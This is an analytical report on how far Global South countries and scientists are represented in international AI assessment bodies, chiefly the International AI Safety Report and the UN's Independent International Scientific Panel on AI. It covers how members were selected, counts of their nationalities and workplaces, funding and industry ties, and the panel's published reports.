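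The UN advisory body then argued that governments need a shared account of what AI can do before they can usefully discuss rules. The field moves fast, hype is hard to tell from fact, and the companies with expensive laboratories know far more than anybody else. A lack of scientific exchange between countries also creates mistrust. The members thought it most efficient to pool knowledge once, at global level, so their first recommendation was an international scientific panel under the UN. It would publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and occasional papers on urgent issues. They cited the IPCC as a precedent but did not want to copy it.

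The United Nations report proposed a panel of 30 to 50 members with "diverse representation by region and gender", but set no minimum for any region or for women. Membership could rotate, some meetings could take place in the Global South, and working groups could bring in extra people. Governments would nominate some candidates, and others would nominate themselves. Self-nomination, which the IPCC does not allow, would let scientists apply without going through their government. The UN's scientific panel on AI is the direct result of this recommendation, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

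### Does a small group have to be a Northern one?

The main argument for a small invited group is speed. Pouget and colleagues argue that each extra party makes an assessment slower and its purpose less clear, and that a wider scope gives governments more to disagree about. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, by which time a report on AI would be badly out of date. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence and may be more willing to share it with a small group of specialists.

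Pouget and colleagues still favour including more of the world, and they propose two separate reports. The UN would produce one through a slow, broad process that closely involves governments, to win their acceptance. A different organisation would publish the other, a yearly report on advanced AI written by independent scientists and with "greater global inclusion" than the UK's. Finding a host for this second report is hard. They rate the OECD strong on competence but mixed on inclusiveness, and the International Science Council strong on inclusiveness but uncertain on competence. The network of national AI safety institutes rates worst, with uncertain competence and weak inclusiveness.

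The earlier *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) also put technical focus first, recommending a body of experts that would deal only with safety and security and stay out of policymaking. Two of the seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time, and the plan would protect corporate secrets so that companies could share detailed information. Its narrow subject was still compatible with broad membership. The plan called for experts from around the world because governments would otherwise have less reason to trust the results.

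*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) comes closer to defending a selective membership. It concerns the summits that began at Bletchley rather than scientific assessment, but those summits gave the safety report its mandate. The paper recommends two tracks. The first would deal with advanced AI, and countries would qualify through criteria such as their AI capabilities, pool of experts or jurisdiction over leading developers. The second would discuss AI in the public interest with a wider group of countries. First-track countries would choose the summit hosts and sit on the committee that helps decide whom to invite to the second track. Leading AI companies would also join or at least observe the first track, which would give them a more central role than most governments. Bengio is among the 30 co-authors, though the paper notes that not all of them agree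 with every recommendation.

The argument for limiting participation is that the few countries that build frontier AI need to agree, and adding many others would make agreement harder. That makes some sense for a negotiation, in which the countries that host the developers have to change what the developers do. It is a weaker reason for restricting who assesses the evidence, because a scientist can gain the necessary understanding of the systems and their effects in a country without a frontier laboratory. Some countries will have fewer such scientists, especially for the more technical chapters, but one writer in 33 is still very low when Brazil, Chile and India all had academics to send to the advisory panel.

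*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that some Southern countries could affect whether highly capable AI causes a global catastrophe, which the paper assumes for the sake of argument is the greatest danger. Developers might train such a system in data centres there. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Developers also rely on people in some of these countries to rate models' answers, a step in training known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. And programmers anywhere can modify a powerful model once its developer has released it openly.

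Their other argument is diplomatic. Southern countries have shaped international rules before, partly through the stories they told about those rules. On climate change, the idea that a low-carbon transition would hold back growth affected what they would agree to, and on patents they insisted that public health came first. Abungu and colleagues worry that if these countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, they might resist safety rules they had no part in justifying.

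The technical part of this argument supports including India, Singapore and Brazil, which already have seats on the safety report's panel, more than including all 118 countries in the UN's count. The diplomatic part applies to more countries, because small countries can matter as members of a bloc.

Critics also say that small groups miss evidence. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania often have to use systems trained on Western data, which work less well because they don't account for local conditions and cultural practices. Limited internet access makes the problem harder to fix because it restricts the data that local researchers can collect. Only 37% of people in Africa are online, compared with 67% worldwide. Most of this evidence is about AI systems rather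 than assessments of them, but it suggests that a team working in a few rich countries could overlook some failures.

The choice of topics gives a more direct test. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which puts risks into four groups: environmental risks; system-level risks, such as bias and data protection breaches; structural risks, such as job losses and unequal access; and risks to African values. After what they call extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. The African Union's strategy includes all four, with copyright under intellectual property, one of the structural risks.

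A similar team had covered these topics a year earlier, so the makeup of the team does not explain the narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues reasonably explained that the UN's new panel would handle the broader concerns. The 2026 edition still covers labour markets, and it estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the choice of scope matters to countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its most extreme risks. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data in a foreword to the same edition.

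Pouget and colleagues also warn that if the UN relied too heavily on a single outside report about advanced AI, some governments might feel excluded and reject the result. The Advisory Body made a similar point about trust. The argument is plausible, and people also make it for including more nationalities in the IPCC, but the safety report's clearest loss of support so far has come from a well-represented country. The United States government withdrew its support even though it had a seat on the panel and US institutions employ a third of the writers. Inclusion may therefore make acceptance more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it.

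The safety report's record suggests that the trade-off between speed and inclusion is smaller than it looks. The report has come out about once a year while taking comments from around 30 governments. It is faster than the IPCC mainly because its scope is narrower and no government has to approve the text, and neither of these depends on where the writers work. The Advisory Body's proposed panel of 30 to 50 members would be roughly the size of Bengio's writing team. Replacing ten of the 33 writers with people from Nairobi, São Paulo or Bangalore would make recruitment harder and might add some work across time zones, but it would not make the team larger.

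Researchers from the South have also begun to organise separately. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, officials, academics and companies launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to address the region's weak presence in AI safety governance, as described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Two speakers at the launch had ties to the safety report. Urvashi Aneja, who opened the event, directs the Digital Futures Lab, which reviewed the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the panel.

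A Global South State of AI Safety Report is also forthcoming, according to *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants the UN to connect the new report with the UK-funded one and similar efforts, which have so far worked largely in isolation. A separate report could gather evidence that Bengio's team lacks the contacts or the remit to find. But it would also give policymakers one more assessment to read, and the best-known one could continue with hardly any Southern writers.

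## The UN Scientific Panel on AI: 40 members and where they work

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draft its text, as 33 writers do for the International AI Safety Report, and neither governments nor the UN has to approve it. A seat on the UN panel therefore carries more influence than one on the safety report's Expert Advisory Panel. Most of the 40 members are nationals of Global South countries, but fewer than half work in one.

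The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, a year after the High-level Advisory Body had recommended one. The panel must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and it can add shorter thematic briefs. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and choose 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of disciplines, regions and genders. It also required him to consider candidates from developing countries and to give "due consideration" to nominations from governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

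### What governments bargained over

Tony Oweke, who represented the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. The Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Protecting the panel from big technology companies had much wider support.

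Drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) show that the membership rules changed several times that summer. An early June draft gave weight to government nominations but didn't limit the number of members per country. A draft later that month added a limit of two members per nationality and the phrase "balanced geographic representation". The 17 July draft dropped both the nationality limit and the government nominations, limited members per affiliation instead, and mentioned candidates from developing countries for the first time. The final resolution contains all of these provisions. The drafts don't record who asked for which change, but the result looks like a compromise that gave governments a say in nominations and almost none in the panel's later work.

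A larger role for governments might not have brought in more Southern scientists. Some IPCC focal points in poorer countries have nominated few people or nobody, whereas the UN's open call let researchers apply without their government's help. The Group of 77's proposal would mainly have given more influence to Southern governments, whose aims may differ from those of their countries' scientists.

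Governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides how authors prepare and approve reports, but the UN panel has to write its own procedures. Oweke thinks this is a lot to ask of 40 people who mostly meet online and know little about UN politics.

### The selection and the vote

The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General then recommended 19 women (47.5%) and 21 men. The share of women is close to the 46% in the IPCC's seventh assessment. The FAQ does not break down the applicants by region or gender, so they cannot be compared with the appointees, as the IPCC's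 nominees can.

The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two (the United States and Paraguay), with two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US, which had requested the vote, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and, the Inquirer reported, complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over a possible conflict of interest. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank.

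Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote. The group's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomed the recommended list and said that selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit, and should ensure regional and academic diversity. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

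Another 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a scientist with experience at the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and argues that absence "often signals quiet dissatisfaction". That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Small missions cannot staff every meeting, some states may have wanted to avoid openly opposing the US, and others may have lost their vote by falling too far behind with their UN dues. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had just paid enough to avoid this. The Caribbean states, at least, do not seem to have been unhappy with the panel, since St Kitts and Nevis welcomed it on behalf of 14 of them at an Assembly briefing in June.

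### Counting the members

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives one nationality and a short biography for each member. The 40 members represent 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the US. Under Carbon Brief's definition, 23 come from the Global South: 11 from Asia, eight from Africa, and four from Latin America and the Caribbean.

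This majority depends on four members whose countries could be classified as North or South. Türkiye spans Europe and Asia, while Israel, South Korea and Singapore are high-income economies. Israel and South Korea also joined the EU's statement after the vote. The South still has 22 members if only Türkiye is counted as North, but it has 19, just under half, if all four countries are.

The biographies also show where most members work. Five of the 23 Southern nationals work at Northern universities: Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal), Hoda Heidari (Iran) and Alvitta Ottley (St Kitts and Nevis) in the US, Rita Orji (Nigeria) in Canada, and Mennatallah El-Assady (Egypt) in Switzerland. No Northern national appears to work in the South.

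Another four members are harder to assign to a location. Tegawendé Bissyandé, from Burkina Faso, co-founded an AI centre at Université Joseph Ki-Zerbo there and is a professor at the University of Luxembourg. Maria Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. Bilal Mateen (Pakistan) is chief AI officer of PATH, a global health organisation, and Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde) runs the company CoastGIS. The biographies of Mateen and Dramé give no location.

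| Basis of the count | Members from the South | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality, Carbon Brief's definition | 23 | 58% |
| Nationality, without Türkiye, Israel, South Korea and Singapore | 19 | 48% |
| Place of work, all four hard cases in the South | 18 | 45% |
| Place of work, all four hard cases in the North | 14 | 35% |

(The last two rows assume that Carlos Coello Coello and Haitao Song, whose biographies name no employer, work in Mexico and China.)

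Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, made a similar count and found nine members in the US, four in the UK, and more than half in Europe and North America. Kherroubi Garcia seems to have counted Ressa, Mateen and Dramé in the US or the UK, and Bissyandé in Luxembourg, which matches the lowest figure in the table, 14 of 40 (35%). Even that share is far higher than the safety report's one writer in 33 (3%), and the highest figure, 18 of 40 (45%), would slightly exceed the IPCC's 42%.

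Africa's representation falls the most when members are counted by where they work rather than by nationality. Eight members are African nationals, but Kherroubi Garcia finds that only three work in Africa: Vukosi Marivate in South Africa, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, in Kenya. None of the three works in West or North Africa, although five of the eight are nationals of countries there. The proportion of Africans working outside the continent is also higher than in the IPCC, where it is roughly a third of African authors. Tadesse runs a laboratory for Microsoft, so counting members by their employer's home country would leave Africa with two.

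The limit of two members per nationality did not prevent this concentration because it does not restrict where members work. Only two of the nine members who work in the US sit on the panel as American nationals. Of the other seven, four appear to be nationals of Global South countries and three of European countries. A similar limit on country of work would have spread the seats more widely, but it might also have excluded some of the four from the Global South. The limit on affiliation does little to prevent concentration either, since it allows two members from the same university, and Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two.

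Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned that the nationality limit could exclude talented people, especially those with two passports. The UN's list does not show whether this happened because it omits unsuccessful applicants and second nationalities.

The Envoy essay's claim that "more than two thirds" of members come from the Global North or hold a nationality linking them to it also depends on dual nationality. Two thirds of the panel is just under 27 people, and the UN's list has 17 Northern nationals, so at least ten of the 23 Southerners would need a Northern nationality as well. Even if Türkiye, Israel, South Korea and Singapore counted as Northern, six others would still need one. The list cannot rule this out, but the essay names nobody, and the figure looks too high. The essay's claim that most members are affiliated with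 Northern institutions or multinational technology companies is better supported.

### Do migrant scientists represent the South?

Kherroubi Garcia connects the gap between the two counts to Africa's "brain drain", but does not see it as simply a loss. Members who have moved abroad are still Senegalese, Iranian or Nigerian, and knowing two places can make their science better. These are good reasons not to count Dieng or Heidari as just another American academic. They also apply to Europeans who have moved, such as Anna Korhonen, a Finn at Cambridge.

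The Envoy essay objects that this kind of inclusion works through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity", so a country can appear on the list when none of its universities do. A place on the panel brings contacts and prestige, which probably benefit a member's students and colleagues most. A member who works in New Jersey has few students or colleagues in Dakar. Migrant scientists can therefore improve the panel's knowledge without doing much for research in the countries they left.

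Bissyandé is an exception, having helped to build a research centre in Burkina Faso while holding a post in Luxembourg. Counting members by workplace places Bissyandé in Europe, while counting them by nationality doesn't distinguish Bissyandé from somebody with no remaining professional ties to Burkina Faso. Listing members' main workplace and other current posts alongside their nationality would be more informative.

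### Money and industry ties

Northern influence could also come from those who fund the panel or employ its members. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The panel's first report did not give the amounts or conditions of their funding. Tucker and colleagues do not regard this as evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a body concerned about the concentration of AI in rich countries depends on money from three of them.

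The resolution encourages donors to pay for the travel of participants from developing countries, so wider participation depends partly on donations. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, told the Assembly in June that an April retreat in Madrid had been vital to the first report, and asked for funds to hold more. The panel otherwise works online, and most members attend two or three meetings a week. IPCC authors from developing countries were less satisfied with virtual work than other IPCC authors.

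Four of the 40 members have their main job at large US technology companies, according to Oweke. Judging by the members' biographies, these are Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. As safeguards, the UN says that members must disclose their interests and that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want published disclosures, a committee that can make members step aside, and pooled funding that no single government controls.

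### Does the membership show in the work?

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on capacity-building in November. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, offers a useful yardstick because it appeared in April, before either of them. Danish works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, and set out three priorities for the panel:

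- **Economic and social impacts:** The panel should work out who gains and who loses from AI, including how much value companies extract from developing countries' data.
- **Access and benefit-sharing:** It should assess poorer countries' access to models, infrastructure and finance, and whether existing schemes share the benefits fairly.
- **Fragmented governance:** It should map the many forums that discuss AI rules and check whether they neglect the South's concerns.

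The July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers access most fully. It estimates that the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models and depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". On impacts, the executive summary warns that AI could widen inequality and shift wealth from workers to owners of capital, but it does not estimate the value of the South's data. It calls existing governance instruments fragmented but does not discuss which forums exclude the South.

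Tucker and colleagues argue that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers structural inequalities in much less depth, reflecting the research interests of some prominent members. The central warning on the panel's own web page is indeed that safeguards are failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. But the report also gives considerable space to inequality between countries, with roughly six of the 13 or so pages of main evidence covering the concentration of AI development, uneven access and the capacity to use AI. The criticism may still hold for other harms, such as discrimination by systems already in use.

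The report is also broader than the 2026 edition of the safety report, which Bengio chaired too, covering human rights, the environment, culture and children as well as advanced AI. The panel's membership is more diverse, but the General Assembly had told it to assess opportunities and impacts as well as risks, so almost any 40 people would have had to write a broader report.

Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations were not the hardest part, and that members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across them on most issues (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). This could mean that the evidence was clear, or that many members have similar training. The panel's report would not show a North–South disagreement, because it presents a broad consensus and does not record individual dissent.

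People outside the panel also helped with the report. Mila, Bengio's institute, says several members of its community contributed. Their role may have been small, but the IPCC's experience with contributing authors shows that informal help can shift a balanced team back towards the North.

The November brief is closer to what developing countries had asked for. It argues that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for example by adapting openly available ones to local needs. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that local data is the most reusable investment and currently the least funded. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. The panel recommends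 tests developed with native speakers. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports the panel's figures for generative AI use between April and June, which were 28.8% of working-age people in the North and 16.2% in the South.

Some members who work in the South have spent years on these problems. Leslie Teo leads SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia, and Marivate co-founded Masakhane, which works on African languages. They may well have influenced the brief. But China and the Group of 77 had also pressed for work on capacity-building, and the July report had already identified language gaps. Tucker and colleagues have called for an account of how the panel selects its topics. Without one, it is hard to separate the members' influence from that of governments.

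The brief also leaves some of the South's requests unanswered. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 asked how the panel would address finance, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers. The UN's summary of the brief describes training programmes, shared computing and local language resources, but does not mention the Group's three subjects or the benefit-sharing schemes that Danish wanted the panel to assess. This is partly because the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, but it could still assess the evidence on how well existing schemes work.
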